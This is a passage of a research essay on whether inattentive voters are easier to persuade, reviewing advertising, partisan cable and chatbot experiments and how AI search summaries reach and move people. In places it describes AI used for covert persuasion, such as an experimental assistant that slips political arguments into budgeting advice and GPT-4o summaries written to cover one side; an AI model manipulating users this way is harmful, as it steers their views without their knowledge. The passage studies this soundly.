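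In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested how much responses to advertisements differ. In 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, they randomly assigned people from national samples to watch either recent campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 political advertisements, with 34,000 participants. On average, the advertisements moved ratings of the candidate they targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

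Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved by similarly small amounts, although people often assume that voters without a party are easy to sway. But Coppock and colleagues compared people by party, not by awareness. Small effects also make groups hard to compare. The estimated difference between Democrats and Republicans was 0.035 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so one group could have been considerably more responsive than the other in relative terms. The experiments do rule out a large absolute difference. An inattentive group that moved twice as far as average would still have moved only a tenth of a point.

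The timing of the advertisements provides another indirect test. Voters had fewer party cues during the primaries, so on Zaller's account they should have been easier to persuade then. Instead, general-election advertisements moved ratings by an estimated 0.12 points or so more than primary ones, although the difference was too uncertain to treat as real.

The 59 experiments also suggest why past studies of awareness disagree. Their results varied no more than one would expect by chance, yet one experiment in May seemed to show an advertisement backfiring by nearly half a point, and one in October seemed to show a gain of more than half a point. If journals had published only striking results like these, readers might have developed a theory to explain the difference. When a small study finds a big difference between attentive and inattentive people, that difference could also be due to chance.

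Responses could still differ by traits that these experiments did not measure. For example, people who prefer watching entertainment to news might respond differently, as Arceneaux and Johnson concluded about partisan television.

### What the chatbot experiments report

The largest chatbot experiments provide little evidence about political awareness. The British experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had 76,977 participants, and the researchers recorded political knowledge for some of them, but used it to help chatbots tailor their arguments. Their main results compare models, training methods and rhetorical strategies, not more and less knowledgeable people. Tailoring arguments to a person's knowledge, party, age and other traits added less than half a point to the average effect. Some people could still have been easier to persuade than others, whatever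 the argument.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, among Kamala Harris supporters who were not already certain to vote, those who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot rated their chance of voting about 5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who talked to a pro-Trump one. Among Harris supporters who were already certain, the difference was half a point. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one, by 4 points among those not already certain to vote and 0.8 points among those who were.

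This is weak evidence that less engaged people are more persuadable, because people who had already put their chance of voting at 100 could not go any higher. Turnout is also a poor measure of awareness, and someone who becomes more likely to vote for a candidate they already support has not accepted an unwelcome message.

Participants in these experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That may narrow the gap between attentive and inattentive people, because it gives everyone a reason for suspicion that only attentive people might otherwise have noticed. When people aren't told the aim, the inattentive could be easier to persuade, relative to attentive people, than these experiments suggest.

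The most direct evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a chatbot. Some chatbots were instructed to argue for one side, while others conversed normally. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points toward the chatbot's position. All of that shift came from the chatbots instructed to argue, which moved opinions over 10 points more than the others, whose effect was not detectable.

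Aldahoul and colleagues expected persuasion to vary with interest in politics, news consumption and familiarity with chatbots, and registered these tests in advance. They found no difference on any of the three. Party was the only trait that clearly mattered, as people changed their views less when the chatbot argued against their own side. This fits the idea that party loyalty can make people resist persuasion even if they pay little attention to politics. However, the measures of interest and news use did not test political knowledge, and not finding a difference doesn't show that there is none.

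Their other result, that normal conversations had no detectable persuasive effect on anyone, may matter more for AI content that people did not choose. A search summary or a built-in assistant usually has no instructions to argue for a side, so it resembles those conversations. If the content inattentive people see is rarely persuasive, it matters less how readily they accept persuasive messages.

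### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

If inattentive people accept messages because they don't see a reason to resist, giving them one should make them more resistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came close to testing this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans through Prolific who each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation about one of these views with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' position without making anything up.

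Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four introductions:

- **No information.** Participants waited at a blank screen.
- **General notice.** The text said that AI systems can be biased, but that companies try to correct this.
- **Light party warning.** Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right.
- **Strong party warning.** The text added true facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It also included a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

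Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong party warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The light warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general notice made no detectable difference. The strong warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%.

So people do resist more when they think a source is on the other side, which supports part of Zaller's mechanism. But their views still shifted a lot. ChatGPT kept most of its influence after people read a message saying it was biased against them and saw a photograph of its maker's chief executive with a politician they probably disliked. This agrees with Coppock's view that people can object to a message and still be persuaded by it.

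In the transcripts, people who saw the strong warning resisted by writing more and arguing more, rather than giving up on the conversation or brushing the chatbot aside. Resisting this way takes effort, and it might come more easily to people who know enough to argue back.

DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether the warnings had a different effect on people who said they knew more about the topic, and found no evidence that they did. This comparison concerns the effect of the warning, not the effect of the chatbot, so it doesn't show that knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people were equally persuadable. It is relevant to one possible reason for a difference, which is that attentive people already spot bias for themselves. If they do, a warning should help inattentive people most. But a person can know a lot about rent control without knowing anything about ChatGPT's politics, and few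 participants in the group without a warning had strong opinions about its bias, so the warning was probably news to nearly everyone. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect differences between the four introductions, and it takes many more people to detect a difference in how a warning affects two subgroups.

A warning can work without mentioning a party. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short general notice that chatbots can be told to persuade or manipulate, and found that it gave people some protection. The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment said instead that chatbots may not be perfectly neutral and that companies were working on it. People seem to be more on guard when told that a chatbot may be trying to change their minds than when told that it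 may not be perfectly balanced. They can use such a warning however little they know about politics.

### When a message has no party label

An AI summary or a chatbot's answer often names no party, which could make attentive people easier to persuade and so narrow the gap between them and inattentive people. A small extension of the earlier example shows when this happens. Let k be the chance that a reader notices the conflict, and d the proportion by which noticing it reduces acceptance. If readers who notice nothing accept the message at a rate of .80, then:

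P(acceptance | reception) = .80 × (1 − d × k)

The chances of noticing in the table are invented. The third column assumes that everyone who notices the conflict rejects the message (d = 1). The last column uses the 28% reduction from DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning (d = .28).

| Message | Chance of noticing: low, high awareness | Acceptance if d = 1: low, high | Acceptance if d = .28: low, high |
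|---|---|---|---|
| Names the party | .70, .95 | .24, .04 | .64, .59 |
| No party, familiar argument | 0, .875 | .80, .10 | .80, .60 |
| No party, new issue | 0, .20 | .80, .64 | .80, .76 |

In the third column, attentive people's acceptance of an unsigned argument rises from .10 on a familiar issue to .64 on a new one. Inattentive people's acceptance stays at .80, so the gap between the groups shrinks from .70 to .16. In this case, leaving out the party increases total persuasion and makes the groups more alike.

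However, an unsigned message can widen the gap compared with one that names the party. A party label helps even inattentive partisans, who need only recognize the other party's name. If an AI summary repeats a familiar party argument without naming the party, attentive people still recognize the argument, but inattentive people lose the only cue they could use, and the gap grows from .20 to .70. AI content may therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on the issue and on what people would otherwise have read.

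An unsigned message won't necessarily persuade people. Velez and colleagues judged that their covert assistant struggled both to get its arguments across and to get them accepted. People may also come to associate AI products with a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has often called AI "woke", and Republicans who received no warning were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If attentive partisans hear such accusations first, they may start to resist chatbots earlier than inattentive ones do.

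The last column of the table matters most for comparing the two groups. If noticing a conflict reduces acceptance by only 28%, the largest difference in the table is between .80 and .60, even though attentive readers of the familiar argument notice the conflict seven times out of eight and inattentive readers never do. Inattentive people would then accept a message only about a third more often than attentive people, so attentive people would change their minds more often if they were just 50% more likely to receive it. The true reduction is probably larger than 28%, however, because some participants ignored or forgot the warning and some in the comparison group already thought that ChatGPT was biased.

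## Whether media choice shields the people who are easiest to persuade

Even if inattentive people accept political messages only slightly more readily than attentive people, they could change their minds often if enough messages reached them. Premise 3 is that media choice keeps the messages from reaching them, because people who find politics dull watch or read something else. The evidence comes mostly from television, where viewers went from having almost no choice to having a great deal.

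### How cable television let people leave

*Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (Arceneaux and Johnson, 2012) reports that the average American home received about six channels in the 1970s, and that most people got their news from three networks with nearly identical bulletins. The networks showed news in the early evening and again late at night, when there was little else to watch. Prior argues in *News vs. Entertainment* that this exposed many people to news when they wanted entertainment, because they first decided to watch television and then picked the program they minded least. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% of respondents said they watched programs because the channel was already on or because someone else wanted to see them. Someone waiting for a comedy would often sit through the news and pick up a few political facts.

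Cable gave these viewers other things to watch. By 2010 the average home had more than 130 channels, and anyone who wanted a comedy at six o'clock could find one. Prior cites a 1999 study by Baum and Kernell in which cable subscribers, especially the less informed, were less likely to watch presidential debates than similar people who had only broadcast television.

Indifference to the news is enough to make people stop watching it once something they like better is on. When Prior showed Americans a list of ten kinds of program, only 5% ranked news first, but only 3% said they disliked it. Half neither disliked it nor put it among their four favorites.

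Prior also interviewed 1,650 people twice, about a year apart, and compared their political knowledge while adjusting for what they had known the first time. People who preferred entertainment knew less than others if they had both cable and home internet, but about as much if they had neither. His estimates imply that having both raised the knowledge score of someone who ranked news first by about 1.1 points and lowered that of someone who disliked news by about 1.2, though these estimates are fairly uncertain. Two other versions of the analysis, which adjusted for knowledge of civics instead, each showed a clear pattern for only one of the two technologies. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021), in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, say it is disputed whether choice widens such gaps.

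If Prior is right, media choice has two opposite effects on inattentive people. They receive fewer political messages, but they also miss information that Zaller thinks would help them resist those messages. A person who has avoided the news for twenty years might be easier to persuade, if a message reached them, than a bored viewer in 1975. That viewer also heard from both parties, because the networks aimed for balance.

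### The remote-control experiments

Arceneaux and Johnson applied the argument to partisan news, meaning cable talk shows that argue for one side, such as those on Fox News (conservative) and MSNBC (liberal). They expected choice to reduce these shows' influence in two ways. Many people would watch something else, and they would be the people the shows would have affected most, since regular news viewers already have firm opinions. The second expectation follows from Zaller's model.

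An invented example shows how much the second expectation matters. Suppose half the population seeks out news and half avoids it, and a show would move the seekers by 2 points and the avoiders by 6. If everyone has to watch, the average effect is 4 points. If the avoiders can leave, it falls to 1, because half the population moves by 2 points and the rest don't move. If the show moved both groups by 4 points instead, the average would fall only from 4 to 2.

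Surveys give the argument some support. Arceneaux and Johnson analyzed a 2010 Pew survey in which people who regularly followed no news source averaged 1.0 correct answers on a short news quiz, compared with 2.6 for regular viewers of Fox's talk shows and 2.4 for regular viewers of MSNBC's. Of those who followed no news, 28% could not or would not rate President Obama's performance, compared with 3% or fewer of the talk-show viewers. The shows' audiences were also small. Four leading partisan shows drew a combined total of about 7.5 million viewers a day in one week of January 2012, compared with the 130 million people who voted in national elections.

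But surveys can't separate a show's effect on its viewers from who chooses to watch it. So Arceneaux and Johnson ran 11 experiments between 2008 and 2011, with nearly 1,700 participants. In six of these, with 845 students and local residents in Riverside, California, the researchers randomly assigned some people to watch a partisan show and others to watch entertainment, with no way to change the channel. Another group got a remote control and could switch between all the programs throughout the session. In the fall of 2011, for instance, the choices were Fox's *The O'Reilly Factor*, MSNBC's *The Last Word*, a pet talent show and a program about renting out homes.

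Comparing the remote-control group with the entertainment group gives something close to an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned a treatment, counting people the message never reached. This effect was smaller than the effect of forced exposure. Partisan shows pushed liberals and conservatives further apart when people had to watch them, but substantially less when people had a remote control. Arceneaux describes one such experiment about the 2010 health care debate. In nearly every study, one cluster of people with a remote control watched almost no politics, while another watched a lot.

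At home, even more people would probably switch away from political shows. The participants had only three or four channels, and the researchers deliberately chose entertainment shows with audiences no larger than those of the political shows. Even with these limited options, choice reduced the effects of partisan news but did not eliminate them.

The remote control experiments show that choice weakens the effect of partisan news, but not which people it protects. To find out, Arceneaux and Johnson used what they call a participant preference design in two experiments, one with 152 students and one with 502 online workers. They described the programs, asked people which one they would choose, and then assigned each person a program at random regardless of their answer. They could then compare people who wanted entertainment but got politics with people who wanted entertainment and got it.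 Partisan shows generally had larger effects on people who preferred entertainment than on people who preferred news. This difference did not appear for every outcome, and in some tests the shows changed which issues people considered important about equally in both groups.

This is the basis for their claim that the people most easily swayed by partisan news are also the most likely to avoid it. However, "swayed" has an unusual meaning here, because Arceneaux and Johnson found that making people watch the other side's news hardened their existing views. A liberal who wanted to watch a dog trainer but had to watch Fox might become more liberal. This changes opinion, but it is the opposite of accepting an unwelcome message, which is the subject of premise 2.

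Another result fits premise 2 poorly. In the two studies reported in *Communication, Persuasion, and the Conditioning Value of Selective Exposure*, partisan shows had the largest polarizing effect on people who were strongly motivated to come up with counterarguments. Zaller's inattentive person rarely comes up with them. These experiments are therefore good evidence that choice weakens the influence of partisan news, but weaker evidence that the people choice protects would have believed what they heard.

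### An experiment that measured preference and choice

The two designs have complementary weaknesses. The remote-control design doesn't identify who would have changed their mind, and the preference design relies on people to predict their own choices. de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, combined them in an online experiment with 7,298 Americans, which went as follows:

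1. Everyone said which of three sources they would choose to read: Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network.
2. They answered questions about themselves and did unrelated tasks, so that their first answer would have less influence on what they did next.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each person to free choice or forced exposure, with an equal chance of each.
4. People with free choice picked an article from one of the three sources. People with forced exposure got one at random.
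5. Everyone answered ten questions about marijuana and drug policy, which the researchers combined into a single score.

The Fox article opposed legalizing marijuana and the MSNBC article supported it, but their wording was otherwise nearly the same. The Food Network article covered topics such as saving money on groceries. On a 100-point version of the score, where higher means more opposed to legalization, people who preferred and chose Fox scored 16 points higher than people who preferred and chose MSNBC. That gap combines what people already thought with what they had just read, while forced exposure isolates the effect of reading.

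| Source the person said they would choose | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Food Network (entertainment) | 4 points toward Fox's position |
| Fox News | 3.5 points toward Fox's position |
| MSNBC | 1.8 points toward Fox's position, not statistically significant |

People who would rather have read about food could clearly be persuaded. Those who read the Fox article and those who read the MSNBC article ended up 4 points apart, a quarter of the distance between the two channels' own audiences (de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues call it about a third). Compared with reading about food, the Fox article moved these people by about 1 point and the MSNBC article by about 3.

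De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that people who prefer entertainment are the most vulnerable to slanted news, but their experiment can't establish this. Entertainment fans moved half a point more than Fox's own audience, and the margin of error on the 4-point estimate was about 3 points either way. Both this difference and the larger one between entertainment fans and MSNBC fans could be due to chance.

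The results also differ from Arceneaux and Johnson's on how people respond to the other side. Fox fans who read the MSNBC article ended up more favorable to legalization than those who read the Fox article. This persuasion fits Coppock's finding that different groups tend to move in the same direction. The topic may explain part of the difference between the studies. The researchers chose marijuana partly because the parties were not far apart on it, which gave people less reason to defend their side. But they found broadly similar patterns for fracking, charter schools and military strikes against the Islamic State.

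The free-choice group tested whether people could predict what they would read. Of those who had said they preferred entertainment, 81% chose the food article. If the other 19% were inconsistent at random, this blurred the groups together, and the real difference between entertainment fans and Fox fans could be larger than half a point. If their inconsistency was related to how people respond to news, the estimates could be wrong in either direction. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated that if people who say they would choose entertainment differed by as little as 2 points in their average opinions from people who actually choose it, the data could no longer establish which way entertainment fans had moved. Allowing for sampling error, a difference of 1 point was enough.

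### Preferring entertainment and knowing little

All of these experiments sort people by what they would rather watch or read, which is only loosely related to political awareness. The choices in the 2019 experiment were two partisan channels and a food channel, with no ordinary news. A well-informed voter who reads a daily newspaper and can't stand either partisan channel might well have chosen the food channel. In the free-choice group, 31% of Democrats, 28% of Republicans and 42% of people who leaned toward neither party chose it.

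The number of avoiders also depends on what else is available. When the researchers offered several kinds of entertainment instead of one, so many people chose entertainment that studying the rest would have required a far bigger sample. Many people who would read a Fox article when the alternative is grocery tips would presumably choose football scores over either. This strengthens the argument that choice keeps people away from politics, since people usually have many more than three options. But if most people avoid partisan news when the entertainment is good enough, avoiding it is weak evidence of how much a person knows.

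One way around this is to observe what people do. In *Media Measurement Matters*, a follow-up to the 2019 experiment, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues recruited 3,513 American adults, nearly all of whom let a company record their web browsing. They divided people into thirds by the share of their visits that went to news sites in the month before the study. In the bottom third, news made up less than 7% of visits. The 1,757 people in the forced-exposure group read two articles from Fox, MSNBC or the Food Network. The political articles were about education policy.

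People in the bottom third became significantly more conservative after reading Fox and significantly more liberal after reading MSNBC, compared with those who read about food. In the other two thirds, both effects were smaller and not statistically significant. This is better evidence than the 2019 experiment gave that people who avoid news are easier to persuade, because it relies on their behavior instead of their stated taste.

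The evidence still isn't conclusive. The study split 1,757 people across three sources and three levels of news use, leaving about 195 in each combination, and Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this makes differences between groups hard to test. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant one in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. The records also came mostly from desktop computers, so a person who listens to radio news all day could look like someone who avoids news.

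The browsing records matched stated preferences poorly. People who said they preferred entertainment visited slightly less news, but the difference disappeared once Wittenberg and colleagues accounted for background characteristics, including political knowledge, and for how much news people said they followed. People who seldom visited news sites changed their views after reading either MSNBC or Fox, but when the researchers sorted people by stated preference instead, entertainment fans did so only after reading MSNBC.

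The records also suggest that choice protects people less than the television research implies. Nearly everyone in the tracked group visited at least one news site in the month before the study, and 97% of them made 20 or more visits. Many of those visits were to web portals or to stories about sports and celebrities, so they may not have involved politics, but people who avoid political news are still often one click away from it.

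### What a default channel would have to remove

In these experiments, the ability to switch away protected inattentive people. Many of them changed the channel when they had a remote control, and partisan news had less effect. When they had no choice, people who preferred entertainment changed their opinions about as much as Fox's own audience did. There is no sign that disliking politics makes people resistant to political content once they are exposed to it.

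People switch away only if they have a better alternative. Broadcast viewers in 1975 could turn off the set, but many kept watching the news because every channel was showing it. Arceneaux and Johnson mention a modern equivalent, the television in a dentist's waiting room. The patient can leave only by giving up the appointment.

People don't decide to start watching or reading a default AI channel, but they may still be able to stop. Someone who comes across a political video in a feed can swipe past it faster than they could change a television channel, and the next video may be about something they love. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues warned in 2019 that political operators had a strong incentive to reach entertainment fans through social media feeds and through advertisements that look like ordinary content, because neither requires people to choose to read political news. But people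 may not stay long enough to take in news they come across this way.

Under premise 4, a default channel bypasses people's choice of media. To do this, it would have to keep people from switching away easily or in time, which it could do in two main ways.

- **Attaching politics to something the person wants.** If an assistant puts a political argument in the middle of a reply about household budgeting, the user can't skip the argument without risking missing the advice. The covert assistant built by Velez and colleagues worked like this, and its effect was still small.
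- **Delivering the message before the person recognizes it.** Viewers know roughly where Fox and MSNBC stand, and many avoid them for that reason. A two-sentence AI summary has no familiar logo, and a person can finish reading it before noticing that it takes a side.

The 2019 figures allow a rough estimate of how many entertainment fans such a channel would have to reach. If the effects in the table apply to everyone who reads a political article, reading one changes entertainment fans by an average of 4 points and Fox fans by 3.5. Entertainment fans as a group would therefore change more only if the share of them who read one was more than seven-eighths of the share of Fox fans who did. When people had a free choice, 84% of Fox fans chose the Fox article, while only 19% of entertainment fans chose either political one. At those rates, the average changes would be about 2.9 points for Fox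 fans and 0.8 for entertainment fans. For the two averages to be equal at that rate for Fox fans, a default channel would have to get about 74% of entertainment fans to read a political article.

This calculation is crude because it treats the difference between the Fox and MSNBC articles as the effect of reading either one, and because the 19% who chose against their stated preference may not respond like the rest. It also compares total change, and the threshold for added change is much lower. If a default channel raised the share of entertainment fans who read a political article from 19% to 40%, it would add about 0.8 points to their average change. The channel would add almost nothing for Fox fans if it reached only those who had already chosen to read the same message.

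## Whether AI search summaries reach and move inattentive people

Search engines show AI summaries that nobody requested, but only after someone types a query. A summary can change an inattentive person's opinion only if that person searches for something that touches on politics, the search engine produces a summary, the person reads it, and the text favors one side. Inattentive people could drop out at any of these steps. If they drop out much more often than attentive people, summaries will resemble the invented example in which AI answers to political questions reached 2% of the least aware group and 40% of the most aware.

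### Who searches for politics

Very few searches are about parties or politicians. *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors* (Puschmann, Rauxloh and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys with browsing records from the phones and computers of 1,863 Germans. They made 9.8 million searches over 20 months, and 0.18% of these named a major party or one of 11 prominent politicians. Only 27% of those who used a search engine made even one such search.

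Political interest was the strongest predictor of whether someone had searched for a party or politician. Each step up a four-level scale of interest raised the chance of having done so by about 7 percentage points, after adjusting for age, gender and education, so the gap between the least and most interested people was around 20 points. Interest in news made no clear difference after accounting for political interest. Zaller listed political interest as one measure of awareness, so this is fairly direct evidence that inattentive people drop out at the first step.

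Menchen-Trevino and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the United States, where they followed the searches of 45 politically diverse people for six months. People interested in politics did most of the political searching. Autocomplete suggestions and lists of trending topics, which might lead someone to politics unprompted, played only a small part. The sample was tiny, but the results agree with the German ones.

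People with strong feelings about a politician are also more likely to search for them. The Germans who strongly disliked a politician had 54% higher odds of searching for them than those who felt neutral, and those who strongly liked one had 49% higher odds. Someone who finds politics dull probably feels neutral about most politicians. But some people in the panel just wanted to read about the finance minister's wedding or see photographs of Bavaria's premier as a young man, and an inattentive person might well search for either.

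American polling suggests the same gap. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll in which undecided voters were less likely than others to use Google to learn about candidates. The pollsters recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, which probably missed many people who ignore anything political, so the true gap between attentive and inattentive people may be larger.

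A mishap in the Texas Senate race shows that the people likely to see a misleading summary of this kind are those who follow politics fairly closely, such as people trying to fund a candidate. In *现在，我们甚至要争取AI的选票了*, the Chinese translation of an article for The Atlantic, the journalist Will Oremus (2026) reports that people asked Google how to donate to the Democratic candidate, James Talarico. Google's AI answer recommended several links, including one to a page that used Talarico's name and picture but sent the money to a Democratic senator in Colorado. At least three people gave a total of $1,011 to the wrong campaign.

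### Practical questions that touch on policy

Counting only searches that name parties or politicians misses many others that could lead to political content. Puschmann and colleagues also found 14,395 searches for "ukraine", nearly four-fifths as many as for all the parties and politicians combined. They did not try to count practical questions with political answers. Someone whose food stamps have shrunk might type "why did my food stamps go down", and the answer might describe a new law, who passed it, and the reasons for and against it.

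That person asked a question without choosing to read about politics. They resemble a 1970s television viewer who sat through the news while waiting for a comedy, except that the political content in the answer concerns something they want to know. Practical questions are probably the main way a search summary could reach someone who never looks up a politician.

Long searches and searches phrased as questions are more likely to produce an AI summary than short ones. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), researchers collected the Google searches of 900 US adults in March 2025 and reran them a few weeks later to see which produced summaries. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "why" or "what" and for 53% of searches of ten words or more, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. A person who types a senator's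 surname is therefore much less likely to get a summary than one who types a full question about a benefit payment.

### How often a summary appears

Summaries have quickly become common. In the Pew data, 18% of searches produced one, and 58% of people made at least one such search during the month. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that about 42% of searches produced summaries in January and February 2026. Their participants were active desktop users recruited through Prolific, so some of the difference may come from who took part. By May 2026, Google's summaries were reaching 2.5 billion users worldwide, according to the newsletter Anchor Change.

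The best evidence on political searches comes from Australia. In the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), Shir Weinbrand reports on more than 17,000 result pages from April to June 2025, covering political issues, elections, politicians and political news. Nearly half of the searches produced an AI summary, although Google had suggested it would limit the feature for news.

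Searches about political issues produced longer and more structured summaries, often without prominent links to the sources, while searches about political news and process tended to produce sparser ones. For some searches, most often those about a political figure or a sensitive topic, Google showed only a notice that no summary was available. Google therefore seems to limit its summaries most on the searches that attentive people are most likely to make. An inattentive person who asks about rent or health insurance could easily get a fuller summary than an attentive person who asks about a party leader.

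The Australian figures may not apply to American elections, because Google keeps changing what it shows. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that in February 2026 Google switched from written summaries to only links for election searches in a browser's private mode. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that in October of that year AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, declined to tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election. Users in several other countries got a direct answer. A Google spokesperson told Oremus that the company shows AI answers on election topics only when it is confident of their quality.

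Surveys can show which groups notice AI search summaries, but not how many of those summaries are political. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that in August 2025, 65% of US adults said they came across AI summaries at least sometimes, 17% said they rarely or never did, and 13% were not sure. The table gives the share of each group who said they saw summaries often or extremely often.

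| Group | See AI summaries often or extremely often |
|---|---|
| All adults | 45% |
| Aged under 30 | 62% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| College graduates | 57% |
| Adults without a college degree | 38% |
| Liberal Democrats | 56% |
| Moderate or conservative Democrats | 43% |
| Moderate or liberal Republicans | 41% |
| Conservative Republicans | 43% |

Pew did not break these results down by attention to politics. The gap between college graduates and others suggests that inattentive people see fewer summaries, but education is only a rough measure of political knowledge. The results by age suggest the opposite, since young adults generally follow politics less closely than older ones.

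These answers also depend on people recognizing a summary when they see one. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, about a fifth of participants wrongly reported whether the page they had just looked at contained an AI summary. Some of the 19-point education gap could therefore be a difference in how often people notice summaries. The same problem affects a September 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which Oremus cites. Nearly 40% of respondents said they had received election information from Google's AI summaries in the past month, ten times the share who said they had used a chatbot for it. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure for chatbots. By either estimate, summaries seem to reach far more people than political conversations with chatbots do, but people probably don't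 remember accurately which part of a results page told them something.

### Whether people read it

In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). The 60% may include people who rarely read the summaries, or who read them about recipes but not about tariffs.

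What people do after a search gives some indirect evidence. In Pew's browsing data, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. This comparison alone can't show that summaries caused the differences, because searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. For example, someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to click on anything.

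Agarwal and Sen solved this problem with a field experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that, for two weeks, hid Google's summaries from a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible. 54% of these searches ended without any such click when the summary was hidden, compared with 72% when it was visible. On searches that would not have produced a summary, the two groups behaved alike.

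Summaries cause people to stop looking, presumably because many feel they have read enough to have an answer. Agarwal and Sen found a similar effect for men and women and for white and nonwhite participants, and a larger one among people over 37 and people who felt comfortable with AI tools. They did not separate political searches from others or measure interest in politics, so inattentive people may respond differently.

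Stopping at a one-sided AI summary could matter more for inattentive people, who are less likely to hear the other side elsewhere. The links below the summary may be their only chance to hear it, and the summary makes them less likely to click.

When the experiment removed the AI summaries, more than 95% of participants either noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed, and they were just as satisfied with their searches as everyone else. For a third group, the extension sent all searches to AI Mode. Many of them dropped out, and some installed other software to get ordinary results back. People will go to some trouble to avoid an AI product that gets in their way, but a summary at the top of a familiar page does not bother them enough to do so. This supports premise 4, the claim that default channels bypass people's choice of media, at least for people who have already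 typed a relevant question.

### How far a one-sided summary moves people

The experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to measuring what happens when someone reads a slanted summary. Each participant looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic listed the same twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word summary of these results, which Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

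Each summary therefore condensed one side of a balanced page without adding information, but the summaries shifted average attitudes in both directions. On a six-point scale, attitudes averaged 3.81 among people who saw a summary of the benefits, 3.43 among those who saw no summary, and 3.05 among those who saw a summary of the harms.

Summaries of harms also changed people's intended behavior and policy support, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. Summaries of benefits had no detectable effect on either, though the difference between the effects of the two kinds of summary was too uncertain to treat as real. Policy support matters more for elections than beliefs about whether raw milk is healthy, so the evidence for a political effect is weaker than the headline result suggests.

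Xu and colleagues randomly placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. Summaries of harms moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more at the top than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was 0.10, which was not statistically significant by itself. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Agarwal and Sen found that summaries reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top, but Google chose the placement, so searches with summaries at the top may have differed from the others. More than 80% of the summaries in their data were at the top, so Xu and colleagues' top-of-page results are more realistic than their middle-of-page results.

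In other ways the experiment was less realistic. Xu and colleagues paid people to look at the page, and most spent about a minute or more on it. Roughly three-quarters of those shown a summary said they had noticed and read it. A person checking something on a phone may give the page only a few seconds. Participants also couldn't click on any of the results, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more a summary moves people by discouraging them from reading further. And because the researchers assigned the topics, participants included people who would never have looked up fluoridation.

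### What prior knowledge changes

Xu and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with the health effects of their topic, on a six-point scale. A benefits summary moved attitudes by 0.375 points on average, and the effect was 0.19 points larger for each step down in familiarity. If that relationship is linear, someone one step less familiar than average would move about 0.57 points, three times as much as someone one step more familiar than average, who would move about 0.19.

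That is mixed support for premise 2, the claim that inattentive people accept messages more readily, because familiarity gave no clear protection against summaries of harms. If knowledge protects people in general, it should protect them from both kinds of summary. The researchers also asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand. People who had just learned several surprising things about raw milk might therefore have rated themselves as unfamiliar with it, so their low familiarity would partly reflect how much the page had taught them. Familiarity with raw milk is also an imperfect measure of attention to politics, since a dairy farmer who ignores politics may well know a lot about raw milk.

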